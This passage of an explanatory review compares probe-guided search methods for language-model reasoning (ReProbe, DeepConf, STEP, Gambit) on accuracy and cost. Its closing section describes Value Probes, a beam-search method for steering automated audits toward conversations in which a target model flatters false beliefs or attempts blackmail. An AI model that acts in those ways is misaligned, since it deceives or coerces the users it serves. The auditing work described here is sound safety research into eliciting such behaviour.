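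ReProbe learns only whether a step is correct, so it is not a value function. Some process reward models are closer to being one. Math-Shepherd, for example, is trained on how often a model reaches the correct final answer when it completes a partial solution many times. Ni and colleagues partly compensate for this limitation of ReProbe by asking the judge to look for unnecessary steps as well as wrong ones.

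### One round of beam search

Ni and colleagues keep five partial traces and sample five possible next reasoning steps for each. Suppose the model has written one step on the pens problem. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Partial trace | Scores of its five continuations | Number kept |
|---|---|---|
| A: "8 × 3 = 24, so the pens cost 24 euros before any discount" | 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.42, 0.35 | 3 |
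| B: "The discount applies to orders above 20 euros" | 0.90, 0.86, 0.71, 0.66, 0.40 | 2 |
| C: "Each pen costs 3 euros" | 0.84, 0.80, 0.77, 0.52, 0.31 | 0 |
| D: "The discount makes each pen 4 euros cheaper" | 0.27, 0.24, 0.19, 0.15, 0.12 | 0 |
| E: "8 + 3 = 11, so the pens cost 11 euros" | 0.22, 0.18, 0.15, 0.11, 0.09 | 0 |

The search ranks all 25 candidates together and keeps the five with the highest scores. Three continue trace A and two continue trace B. The continuation of A with a score of 0.42 might be "so the answer is 24 euros", which skips the discount. Traces D and E drop out because of their mistakes. Trace C contains no mistake, but its best continuation scores just below the top five.

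The next round starts from the five survivors. At the end, the search picks the top-scoring trace without a vote. Qwen3-8B's MATH answers have about six steps on average, so a search generates about 150 steps and discards most of them, while ten independent answers would take about 60. Branches with the same prefix can share its KV cache, which reduces the computation needed to extend them. The next section compares the two approaches on fixed hardware.

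### Detecting wrong steps

Ni and colleagues used PR-AUC to measure how well a detector finds wrong steps. Lowering the threshold for flagging a step catches more of the wrong steps but also flags more correct ones. PR-AUC averages precision, the share of flagged steps that are wrong, across all levels of recall, the share of wrong steps that are flagged. A perfect detector scores 1, while random scoring gets roughly the proportion of steps that are wrong. That proportion is about 15 per cent on MATH and more than half on two of the three planning tasks, so a higher PR-AUC on planning than on mathematics does not necessarily mean that a detector works better on planning.

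The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The mathematics average covers MATH, GSM8K and ProofNet, a set of university-level proofs. The other domains are planning (trips, meetings and calendars) and general knowledge (StrategyQA and ScienceQA). Neither ReProbe nor the process reward models were trained on these other domains.

| Scorer | Mathematics | Other domains | All eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
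| Random scores | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| The model's own probability for the step | 0.174 | 0.418 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the best process reward model | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| ReProbe, hidden states, Qwen3-8B labels | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |
| ReProbe, hidden states, DeepSeek-R1 labels | 0.488 | 0.639 | 0.582 |

ReProbe comes close to the best process reward model on mathematics and does better elsewhere. Like SWIFT, it had the advantage of training on traces from the model it was tested on. Its lead outside mathematics was smaller on other models, at 0.003 on Microsoft's Phi-4, 0.007 on Qwen3-1.7B and 0.026 on Qwen3-32B. Across all eight datasets, the best process reward model scored higher than ReProbe on Phi-4 (0.474 against 0.448) and Qwen3-32B (0.613 against 0.585).

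The small transformer seems necessary. Ni and colleagues tried a linear probe that scores one token at a time, using hidden states and DeepSeek-R1's labels, and overall PR-AUC fell from 0.582 to 0.458. A transformer that also scored single tokens reached 0.522, so roughly half of the improvement over the linear probe comes from the transformer and half from scoring whole steps.

In *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026), an article from his university, MBZUAI, project co-leader Artem Shelmanov offers an explanation for the results outside mathematics. He argues that ReProbe measures the model's confidence, and that confidence is much the same in every domain. If so, the model's token probabilities capture this kind of confidence poorly, since they did little better than random scores. ReProbe could then also miss errors that the model makes confidently. A process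 reward model adds knowledge of its own, and combining the two helped on mathematics. On MATH, a logistic regression on both scores reached 0.613, compared with 0.586 for the process reward model and 0.529 for the ReProbe version used in that test.

DeepSeek-R1 labelled the training steps for one ReProbe variant and also graded the test steps for every scorer. A probe trained on R1's labels could therefore score well partly by learning R1's mistakes. But the variant trained on Qwen3-8B's labels scored higher, so the overlap probably does not explain ReProbe's lead.

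Ni and colleagues also compared R1's step labels with human ones. R1 agreed with 95 per cent of 17,067 existing human labels from PRM800K. The researchers then labelled about 1,000 steps from six other datasets themselves, without seeing R1's reasoning. Agreement ranged from 87 per cent on ProofNet to 99 per cent on ScienceQA. About 82 per cent of Qwen3-8B's steps on ProofNet count as correct, so a judge that accepted every step would agree with humans nearly as often as R1 did.

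A smaller problem is that two of the datasets used to test generalisation, StrategyQA and ScienceQA, were not entirely new to ReProbe, because Ni and colleagues used some of their examples to choose the best version of each probe during training. They used no planning problems for this, and ReProbe's average PR-AUC on planning was still 0.80, compared with 0.74 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

### From better detection to better answers

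Final accuracy is only loosely related to how well a method detects wrong steps, although better detection should lead a search to better answers. The next table compares detection with final accuracy on Qwen3-8B. The accuracy columns are averages over the seven datasets that Ni and colleagues used for both methods, which leaves out meeting planning. Best-of-N used ten answers per question, or five for planning.

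| Scorer | Step detection (PR-AUC) | Best-of-N (%) | Beam search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800k | 0.559 | 68.8 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.565 | 69.5 | 70.7 |
| ReProbe, hidden states, Qwen3-8B labels | 0.604 | 70.3 | 73.2 |
| ReProbe, hidden states, DeepSeek-R1 labels | 0.582 | 69.9 | 76.6 |
| ReProbe, attention and logits, Qwen3-8B labels | 0.559 | 70.2 | 75.5 |
| ReProbe, attention and logits, DeepSeek-R1 labels | 0.551 | 70.8 | 70.0 |

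A single answer is right 67.6 per cent of the time, and at least one of the sampled answers is right 84.4 per cent. Best-of-N with ReProbe improves on a single answer by 2 to 3 points, out of a possible 17. Of the four variants, the one with the lowest PR-AUC gives the best result, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Ni and colleagues report majority vote for only three datasets. It does about as well as ReProbe on GSM8K and is 1.5 to 5 points behind on the two general-knowledge sets.

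The gap between detection and selection is wider on Qwen3-1.7B, which Ni and colleagues tested in its thinking mode, where the model reasons freely and at length. ReProbe treats each sentence of this reasoning as a step. ReProbe's PR-AUC was 0.447, well above the 0.362 of Universal-PRM, a process reward model. Yet best-of-ten selection got 63.0 per cent of questions right with Universal-PRM and 60.6 per cent with ReProbe. Choosing the trace the model had given the highest probability, which needs no trained scorer, also got 60.6 per cent right.

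One reason may be that PR-AUC pools steps from all problems, so a scorer can do well by recognising the hard ones. Campos and colleagues found the same weakness in predictors of program correctness. Many wrong steps are also harmless. A detector gets credit for flagging a mistake even when the model corrects it two lines later and reaches the right answer.

Beam search shows larger gains, up to 9 points over a single answer, but they depend heavily on which ReProbe variant is used. The best of the four variants scores 5 points higher than the better of the two process reward models, and the worst scores lower than both. Ni and colleagues' statement that ReProbe performs best on every dataset is true only if one picks the best variant for each dataset after seeing the results.

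Results also vary by dataset. With the best variant, accuracy rose from 74.1 to 95.6 per cent on ProofNet and from 23.5 to 48.0 on calendar planning, and these two account for most of the average gain. On MATH, a single answer was right 92.4 per cent of the time, and beam search did worse than that with every scorer. It scored between 81.8 and 90.3 per cent with the four ReProbe variants, and 89.8 and 88.1 with the two process reward models. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B also lowered accuracy on StrategyQA from 86.8 to 79.2 per cent, while all ReProbe variants raised it. Ni and colleagues tested on random subsets of the problems, so some of these changes may come from different samples. The drops may also be cases of over-optimisation, which a later section covers.

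The human checks do not help settle this, because they covered only step labels. DeepSeek-R1 graded the final answers on every dataset except GSM8K, where a program compared them with the reference. The large gain on ProofNet therefore depends on R1's ability to recognise a valid proof. A search that removes steps with visible mistakes could produce invalid proofs that R1 is more likely to accept.

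*Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Probing Internal States of Large Language Models* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2026), the project's website, shows larger leads for ReProbe in beam search than the paper supports. For mathematics, it compares ReProbe's 93.7 per cent with 88.5 for the "best" process reward model, although the other process reward model reached 92.4. Its planning averages, 52.7 against 48.3, include StrategyQA, which is not a planning task. Without StrategyQA, the averages are 30.7 and 29.1.

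### How much faster the search becomes

The website also advertises that beam search runs 25 times faster with ReProbe than with state-of-the-art process reward models, and MBZUAI's article gives a range of 2.6 to 25 times. These figures appear to come from a timing experiment in the paper that did not involve beam search. Ni and colleagues scored 500 finished MATH answers one at a time, excluding the time the model took to write them. ReProbe took 13 to 14 seconds, including the time spent extracting its features.

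The factor of 25 fits Math-Shepherd, which took 5 minutes 51 seconds. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is about the same size, took 34 seconds, while a process reward model with only 1.5 billion parameters took 8 minutes 20 seconds. Ni and colleagues attribute such inconsistencies to differences in software. The two process reward models they used in beam search took 34 and 37 seconds, so ReProbe scored answers about two and a half times as fast.

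The whole search must speed up by less, since the model has to write the same number of steps with either scorer. If the process reward model stores its intermediate results from earlier steps, the arithmetic is the same as for finished answers, and a 7-billion-parameter scorer nearly doubles the total.

The ratio is higher if the process reward model rereads the whole trace after every step. With six steps of equal length, it reads 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 steps instead of 6, or 3.5 times as many tokens. Scoring then takes 49 billion operations per token written instead of 14 billion. Qwen3-8B takes about 16 billion operations to write each token, so the whole search needs about four times as many operations as with the probe. ReProbe avoids this rereading because it only processes the features of the newest step. As with finished answers, the probe's advantage would probably be smaller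 in elapsed time.

Ni and colleagues also tested using ReProbe to score every step first and sending only those that look doubtful to the process reward model. On MATH, this avoided about 56 per cent of the calls to the process reward model and left the PR-AUC unchanged at 0.585. On ProofNet, it avoided 31 per cent, again without lowering the PR-AUC. They measured this only for step detection, so the effect on a search is unknown.

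Probes can also save computation by ending the reasoning early. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, report that their method cut thinking tokens by up to 60 per cent without loss of performance on data like those it was trained on, and by up to 20 per cent on other data.

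## Branching against independent sampling on a fixed hardware budget: Gambit

Beam search with ReProbe generates about 150 steps for every answer it returns. The same hardware could instead generate many independent answers and choose among them by vote, so a search has to be compared with that alternative. *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on a single GPU. Its search method, Gambit, works on up to 256 traces of a problem at once. It stops the traces that a probe scores lowest and starts new branches from the highest-scoring ones.

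Gambit was tested on three open reasoning models: Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. The problems came from GPQA, the 2025 and 2026 AIME, and the 2024 and 2025 HMMT, a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. On the competition problems, these models typically write 16,000 to 33,000 tokens per trace.

### Stopping weak traces early

Two earlier methods stop weak traces without replacing them. The first, DeepConf, has no trained probe. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, compute the model's confidence at each token from the probabilities P(j) of the k most likely next tokens:

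C = −(1/k) Σ ln P(j)

C is 2.3 if the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01, and 0.8 if they have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. C is high when the model strongly prefers one token, because the others then have tiny probabilities. DeepConf averages C over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores a trace by its lowest window average. For each problem, the model first writes 16 complete traces. The stricter version of the method sets a threshold that only the best tenth of these pass, and stops any later trace as soon as its window average falls below that threshold. DeepConf then picks the answer by a confidence-weighted vote among the surviving traces.

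With up to 512 traces per problem, this raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 82.3 to 86.4 per cent and saved 69 per cent of the tokens. It works less well when a model is confidently wrong. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, Fu and colleagues found that keeping only the most confident tenth of the traces, by one version of their measure, lowered accuracy on HMMT 2025 from 92.9 to 88.9 per cent. The gains may also depend on very many traces. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), weights of this kind hardly changed the majority vote over 128 traces, except when the method discarded nine tenths of them.

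The second method, STEP, supplies Gambit's probe. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, split a trace into steps at its blank lines and read the last-layer activation h_n at the token that ends step n. A two-layer network turns it into a score:

p_n = σ(w₂ · ReLU(W₁h_n + b₁) + b₂)

W₁ reduces the activation to 512 numbers, and ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero. For each model, Gambit trains the probe on 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect traces from older HMMT problems. Every step in a trace gets the same label, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

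Liang, Huang and colleagues count these labels among their method's limitations, since a trace with a wrong answer can contain many sound steps. But the labels suit guided search, because a probe trained on them estimates how likely a trace in its current state is to end with the right answer. That makes the probe a value function, unlike ReProbe. On AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, it ranked correct traces above incorrect ones for the same question more reliably than token confidence did, and its ranking improved as the traces grew longer.

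STEP ranks traces by the average of all their scores so far. This average is steadier than the latest score but changes slowly. After a hundred steps at 0.8, ten steps at 0.1 lower it only to 0.74. STEP stops a trace only when the GPU runs out of memory, and it chooses the one with the lowest average. It then takes a vote over the completed traces' answers, weighted by the traces' averages.

### How Gambit branches

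Gambit uses the same probe and the same running average, but it replaces the traces it stops:

1. The model starts 256 independent traces, and the probe scores each step as it ends.
2. Every 200 tokens, Gambit ranks the traces, removes the 16 lowest and starts one new branch from each of the 16 highest. The parent continues alongside its branch.
3. Only a trace that has written at least 12,000 tokens of its own can become a parent. This warm-up is there because early scores are noisy, and it keeps new branches from branching again immediately.
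4. If memory fills up between rounds, Gambit stops the lowest-scoring trace that is still running.
5. The search ends when 256 traces are complete or none is left running. The completed traces vote, with weights based on their scores.

A branch begins with its parent's text and reuses the parent's KV cache, the stored intermediate results that let the model continue without processing that text again.

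Yang and colleagues motivate the design with a hard problem from AIME 2025, which only 6.2 per cent of independent traces solved. They paused 64 traces midway, picked the one the probe scored highest and had the model continue it 64 times. The continuations were correct 87.5 per cent of the time. On another problem, the same procedure raised the share of correct answers from 1.6 to 39.1 per cent. Both problems are illustrations, and Yang and colleagues warn that relying on one prefix can also produce confident wrong answers.

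### Counting the tokens

N independent traces of L tokens cost N × L tokens. N branches that share a prefix of P tokens cost

P + N(L − P).

Independently sampling 256 traces of 30,000 tokens each requires generating 7.68 million tokens. If the traces share their first 15,000 tokens, the total falls to 3.86 million.

This calculation leaves out the tokens generated to find the prefix. In the experiment with 64 traces, the model had to write 64 first halves before the probe could choose one, and then 64 second halves. Together they are as long as 64 complete traces, so branching saved no tokens overall.

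Gambit saves tokens in two other ways. It stops many traces before they finish, as STEP does. It also counts a branch as a completed trace even if only its last part is new. In one run, a branch inherited 31,404 tokens and added 3,649. With Phi-4 on AIME 2026, the median completed trace contained 5,200 new tokens, compared with 14,500 for independent sampling. Because branches reuse earlier tokens, 256 of these traces provide less independent evidence than 256 separate attempts.

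### Memory and waiting time

Memory is usually the tightest limit on sampling many long traces. For every token, DeepSeek-8B's KV cache stores two lists of 1,024 numbers at each of the model's 36 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about 147 kilobytes per token, 4.4 gigabytes for a 30,000-token trace, and 1.1 terabytes for 256 such traces. Yang and colleagues used an Nvidia B300 with 275 gigabytes of memory. If the software uses 90 per cent of that memory and the model's weights take up 16 gigabytes, the cache has room for about 1.57 million tokens, or about 6,100 for each of 256 traces.

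With independent sampling, the serving software then suspends some traces until others finish. Liang, Huang and colleagues measured this delay for 64 traces from DeepSeek-8B on a 96-gigabyte GPU. On HMMT 2025, majority vote took 1,526 seconds of waiting and 1,256 seconds of generation per problem, while STEP took no waiting and 1,024 seconds of generation. STEP generated 43 per cent fewer tokens, but its generation time was only 18 per cent lower. Most of the time it saved came from eliminating the wait.

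The size of the memory also largely determines how many tokens STEP saves. A memory of M tokens can hold M/x traces of length x. The model writes M tokens by the time the memory fills, when each trace has length x₀, and about M ln(L/x₀) more as the surviving traces grow to length L. For M = 1.57 million, x₀ = 6,100 and L = 30,000, the total is about 4.1 million. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, STEP used 4.08 million tokens with DeepSeek-8B on HMMT 2025, compared with 7.65 million for majority vote. Stopping traces at random would save roughly as many tokens, so the probe is useful only if it gives better accuracy than random stopping.

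The same calculation shows a weakness in Gambit's warm-up. When traces are 12,000 tokens long, memory holds only about 130 of them, so Gambit must stop about half of the original traces before branching begins. It selects them based on early scores, which the warm-up is meant to keep it from relying on.

Writing time falls more slowly than the number of tokens because the GPU writes one token for every running trace at each step, and each step requires reading the model's weights and the KV caches from memory. *ETS* (Hooper, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reading usually limits the speed, so the number of arithmetic operations is a poor guide to running time. If half the traces stop, the GPU still reads all the weights at every step and still has to write the longest trace one token at a time.

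Branching adds to this, because each new token in a late branch depends on the whole inherited prefix. Sharing the prefix reduces the memory needed to store it, but the GPU reads it less often only if the attention code is written for shared prefixes. Gambit's completed traces were also longer than STEP's for DeepSeek-8B on AIME 2026, with a median of 35,800 tokens against 16,500. For Phi-4 on HMMT 2025, Gambit used 37 per cent fewer tokens than STEP but took 30 per cent longer.

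In return, Gambit leaves the GPU idle less. STEP does not replace the traces it stops, so the GPU processes fewer and fewer traces while still reading all the weights at every step. Gambit replaces them, and with Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026 it completed 0.216 traces per second, compared with 0.098 for STEP.

### Accuracy, tokens and time

The table shows three of the fifteen model and benchmark combinations that Yang and colleagues tested, each with a limit of 256 traces. Tokens and time are per problem.

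| Model and benchmark | Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens (millions) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2024 | Majority vote | 50.8 | 7.62 | 5,358 |
| | DeepConf | 58.3 | 4.28 | 3,231 |
| | STEP | 61.7 | 4.02 | 2,016 |
| | Gambit | 65.0 | 3.00 | 1,912 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | Majority vote | 83.3 | 6.76 | 4,078 |
| | DeepConf | 81.7 | 3.75 | 2,692 |
| | STEP | 83.3 | 3.71 | 1,519 |
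| | Gambit | 85.8 | 4.21 | 1,571 |
| Phi-4, HMMT 2025 | Majority vote | 73.3 | 5.56 | 4,046 |
| | DeepConf | 74.2 | 3.02 | 2,832 |
| | STEP | 75.0 | 2.78 | 1,222 |
| | Gambit | 75.8 | 1.75 | 1,589 |

On HMMT 2024, Gambit scores 14.2 points higher than majority vote and 3.3 points higher than STEP, a difference of one problem in a set of 30.

Yang and colleagues' results do not support their claim that Gambit "strictly dominates" the existing methods. Gambit beat every other method on both accuracy and token use in only seven of the fifteen combinations. It had the highest accuracy in eleven and tied for it in three. In the remaining one, DeepSeek-8B on GPQA, DeepConf was more accurate (68.7 against 68.2 per cent) and used fewer tokens (1.68 against 2.21 million). Gambit was more accurate than STEP in twelve combinations and equal in three, with an average lead of 1.4 points, but it used more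 tokens than STEP in two and was slower in ten.

Some of the baseline figures also seem to come from the earlier paper. The two papers share twelve combinations of model and benchmark. In ten of them, Yang and colleagues' token count for majority vote is, to the nearest thousand, four times what Liang, Huang and colleagues reported for 64 traces. Separate runs are unlikely to agree so closely, so Yang and colleagues probably multiplied the earlier counts. This is reasonable for majority vote, because its token count grows in proportion to the number of traces.

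Many of the DeepConf figures show the same pattern. It matters more there because DeepConf needs its 16 complete traces only once per problem. For Qwen3-4B on HMMT 2025, Yang and colleagues report 4.15 million tokens for DeepConf. Counting the 16 traces once gives about 3.5 million, which is what Gambit used.

A more serious problem is that Yang and colleagues did not test independent sampling with a vote weighted by the same probe. Liang, Huang and colleagues did, with 64 complete traces per problem. The next table shows their results alongside Gambit's, with token counts in millions in brackets. The majority vote used the same 64 traces as the weighted vote.

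| Model and benchmark | Majority vote, 64 traces | STEP, 64 traces | Probe-weighted vote, 64 traces | Gambit, 256 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 88.3 (1.13) | 90.0 (1.45) | 90.0 (3.07) |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 65.0 | 70.0 (1.11) | 71.7 (1.71) | 67.5 (3.49) |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 68.1 | 68.5 (0.54) | 69.2 (0.57) | 70.2 (1.83) |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 85.0 (0.99) | 85.0 (1.69) | 85.8 (4.21) |
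| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 70.0 | 73.3 (1.09) | 75.8 (1.91) | 75.8 (3.81) |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 67.1 | 68.2 (0.64) | 68.5 (0.73) | 68.2 (2.21) |

The weighted vote does about as well as Gambit with at most half the tokens. It is more accurate in two of the six cases, equal in two and less accurate in two. It also does slightly better than STEP in five of the six. Much of these methods' accuracy gain over majority vote therefore seems to come from using the probe to weight the votes, as with LiLaVe. Stopping traces early saves time but slightly lowers accuracy.

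Results from separate papers are only roughly comparable. On HMMT 2025, for example, STEP with Qwen3-4B scored 70.0 per cent with 64 traces in its own paper and 66.7 per cent with 256 in Yang and colleagues' experiments. There is also no such weighted-vote result for HMMT 2024, where Gambit's lead over majority vote was largest. To find out how much branching itself contributes, someone would have to run both methods on the same GPU with the same number of tokens.

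### Votes that share their mistakes

Majority vote relies on traces making different mistakes, but branches share every mistake in their common prefix. If the prefix for the pens problem already includes the wrong conclusion that the discount doesn't apply, the branches will all tend to answer 24 euros, and their shared mistake will look like independent agreement.

Suppose each independent answer is right 60 per cent of the time and all wrong answers are the same. A majority of 5 answers is right 68 per cent of the time, a majority of 25 about 85 per cent and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. Suppose instead that all the answers branch from a single prefix, which is sound two times out of three. Each branch is right 90 per cent of the time if the prefix is sound and always wrong if it is flawed. A single branch is still right 60 per cent of the time, but a majority of 5 is right only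 66 per cent, and no number of branches can raise this above 67 per cent.

If a probe picks a sound prefix 90 per cent of the time, 5 branches give the right answer 89 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for 5 independent answers. But the probe limits branching to 90 per cent accuracy, while independent voting keeps improving as answers are added.

More independent votes help only if the right answer is also the most common one. Yang and colleagues describe an AIME 2025 problem where it wasn't. Two diameters at right angles and 25 randomly placed chords cut a disc into pieces, and the solver has to find how many pieces there are on average. Of 512 independent traces from DeepSeek-8B, 34 gave the correct answer, 204, and 90 gave 487/3, so further sampling would probably have confirmed the wrong answer.

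Gambit narrowly solved the problem. It created 1,595 traces and completed 256 of them, 42 of which gave the right answer. Those 42 had a total weight of 24.02, compared with 21.81 for the leading wrong answer, a difference equivalent to about four votes.

One of the high-scoring parents in this run answered 203 because it omitted the undivided disc from its count of regions. A branch that split off near the end first repeated the mistake, then tested the method on the two diameters alone. The method gave three regions instead of four, and the branch corrected its answer to 204. Branches can therefore repair an inherited error, but the probe scored the repaired trace at 0.632, barely above its parent's 0.610. Another branch of the same parent answered 559/3 and scored 0.566, so it had almost as much weight in the vote as the repaired trace.

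### Collapse onto a few prefixes

If a search keeps branching from the same few traces, almost all of its votes may depend on one early decision. Yang and colleagues had to prevent a version of this caused by the memory limit. When Gambit has fewer than 256 active traces, it fills every free place with branches from the highest-ranked traces that have passed the warm-up. Early on, only one or two traces may have passed. Their branches take up memory, which forces Gambit to stop other traces, and the freed places go to more branches from the same one or two parents.

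Gambit breaks this loop by keeping a stopped trace on its list as a "ghost". A ghost uses no memory and writes no tokens, but it counts towards the 256 until it falls among the 16 lowest and Gambit removes it. The list therefore stays full, and each round replaces only 16 traces. Yang and colleagues say that solutions are worse without ghosts, but they don't give figures.

The limit of 16 replacements per round only slows the concentration. Sixteen rounds, or 3,200 tokens, allow 256 replacements, and a high-scoring trace can be a parent in many rounds. Yang and colleagues do not report how many of the original 256 traces still have descendants in the final vote.

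Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, studied the same problem in particle filtering. This method repeatedly draws a new set of traces from the current one, favoring those with higher scores and sometimes drawing the same trace several times. They found that a process reward model scored partial solutions higher than their eventual success justified, which can make the search commit to a few traces too early. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes the risk as especially high when the score comes from the model's own token probabilities, because one brief rise in certainty could fill the whole set with copies of a flawed trace.

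Giannone and colleagues monitor the concentration with the effective sample size,

ESS = 1 / Σ w_i²,

where w_i is the probability of drawing trace i. With four equally likely traces, ESS is 4. If one has a probability of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, it falls to 1.4. When ESS drops below half the number of traces, their method makes the probabilities more equal. On 128 problems from MATH, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 60.2 to 66.4 per cent. But ESS takes no account of ancestry. Four branches of one trace with equal scores also have an ESS of 4, so in a search like Gambit the measure could look healthy after most of the diversity has gone.

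Preserving diversity takes more memory. Hooper and colleagues compared standard beam search with REBASE, which spreads its continuations over more traces. Beam search collapsed onto a few traces even when it was very wide. REBASE was more accurate but ran considerably slower with about the same number of arithmetic operations, because its branches shared less of their KV cache. Their method, ETS, penalizes each separate piece of text it keeps and rewards traces that differ in meaning. It reduced the average KV cache size by a factor of 1.8 compared with REBASE and ran 1.4 times as fast, with little loss of accuracy.

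### Other scorers and settings

Yang and colleagues also replaced STEP's probe with a small transformer that reads the activations at the end of each step so far. With this scorer, Gambit was more accurate than STEP on all five benchmarks for both models they tried. Its average lead was 3.5 points on DeepSeek-8B and 1.5 on Qwen3-4B.

However, replacing the simple probe with the transformer raised Gambit's average accuracy by 1.7 points on DeepSeek-8B but lowered it by 1.6 on Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on HMMT 2024 fell from 65.0 to 61.7 per cent. The same replacement changed STEP's average by less than a point on either model. This suggests that Gambit depends more on its scorer than STEP does, which makes sense because Gambit uses the scores both to stop traces and to decide which ones to multiply.

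Yang and colleagues tested Gambit's settings only with DeepSeek-8B on AIME 2025. They varied the number of traces replaced per round from 4 to 32, the interval between rounds from 100 to 400 tokens and the warm-up from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy changed gradually, and the values they chose were in the middle of a range that worked well. But they also report results on AIME 2025, so Gambit's 85.8 per cent there may be slightly inflated. The 12,000-token warm-up would also need adjusting for other tasks. On GPQA, Qwen3-4B writes only about 9,000 tokens per trace on average, and many traces therefore finish before they can branch.

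## Searching conversations for unwanted behaviour: Value Probes

Most of the searches so far looked for the right answer to a problem, so a program could compare the result with a reference. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) uses a probe to search for conversations in which a model does what its developers don't want, such as flattering a user's false beliefs (sycophancy) or attempting blackmail. This kind of search has no reference answer.

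This kind of audit uses three models. The auditor plays the user, the target is the model under test, and the judge scores how strongly the target shows the behaviour in the conversation. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the standard tool. Its auditor follows one conversation and can return to an earlier turn if the current approach isn't working. The auditor decides when to go back, and Anthropic found that early versions did so too rarely. Jao and Lampinen instead use a beam search, which selects the conversations to continue using a probe on the target's activations.

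### An audit as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task like this as a Markov decision process. The state s is the conversation so far, and the action is the auditor's next message. The target's reply, which involves chance, then produces a new state s′, one turn longer. The reward r(s) is the judge's score for the latest turn, from 0 to 1. The value of a state is its reward plus the rewards that will probably follow, with each further turn counting for less:

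V(s) = r(s) + γ · E[V(s′)], with γ = 0.9.

E stands for the average over the messages the auditor might write and the replies the target might give. A second version assumes that the auditor always picks the best message u:

V*(s) = r(s) + γ · max_u E[V*(s′)].

Nobody can compute these averages exactly, because there are too many possible conversations. Jao and Lampinen therefore use the continuations that past audits actually tried. For each state, one training target takes the mean value of those continuations and the other takes the highest:

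V_mean(s) = r(s) + 0.9 · (mean of V_mean over the continuations)

V_max(s) = r(s) + 0.9 · (highest V_max among the continuations)

The value at the end of a conversation is the judge's score, and the calculation works backwards from there. Suppose the judge scored the four turns of a conversation 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9.

| Turn | Judge's score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
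| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.90 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1.01 | 0.91 |

The first turn gets a value of 0.91, although the judge found nothing wrong with it. A probe that detects current behaviour would be trained to output 0 for that turn. ReProbe detects current behaviour in this way for reasoning steps, while a Value Probe, like the probe in STEP and Gambit, estimates how the text will turn out.

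V_max and V_mean are identical here because each turn has only one continuation. Suppose the auditor had also tried another message after turn 2, and the target model had refused, scoring 0 and ending that branch. V_max for turn 2 is still 1.01, but V_mean falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × (1.01 + 0) / 2 = 0.55. For turn 1, V_max is 0.91 and V_mean is 0.50.

V_max is more optimistic than V*. V* maximises over messages but averages over the target's possible replies to each one. Past audits contain only one reply per message, so V_max maximises over replies as well.

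Neither target quite matches the goal of the search. Jao and Lampinen measure the success of an audit by its peak, the highest score of any turn, whereas a value adds scores up. Four turns that each score 0.5 give the first turn a value of 1.72, well above the 0.91 in the example, though their peak is 0.5. A probe trained on such sums can score a conversation with steady, mild misbehaviour higher than one with a single severe case.

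### What the probe reads

For each turn, Jao and Lampinen take the activations at one layer of the target and average them over all the tokens of the auditor's message and the target's reply to get h. Because the target has read the whole conversation up to that point, h can also reflect earlier turns. The probe estimates the value as the dot product w · h. It omits the logistic function because a value, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. Training minimises the squared difference between the estimate and the value, (w · h − V)². They train a separate probe for each behaviour and each model, using the layer that predicts best on validation data.

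The average includes the auditor's words, so they can raise the probe's estimate whatever the target answers. The judge, however, is instructed to score only the target's replies.

One reason to expect this information in the activations comes from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained probes on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to separate factual answers from false ones. They then gave Gemma a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. For questions on that subject, the probes now rated false answers as more factual than true ones, while their ratings on basic science stayed roughly the same. Jao and Lampinen infer that activations shift as a conversation moves towards a behaviour, and that a probe can measure how far it has moved.

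The same finding is also a reason for caution, because a direction may represent one thing at turn 2 and another at turn 12. The method reduces this risk by including turns from all stages of a conversation in the training data and by comparing only candidates from the same turn, so drift that affects them all equally doesn't change their ranking.

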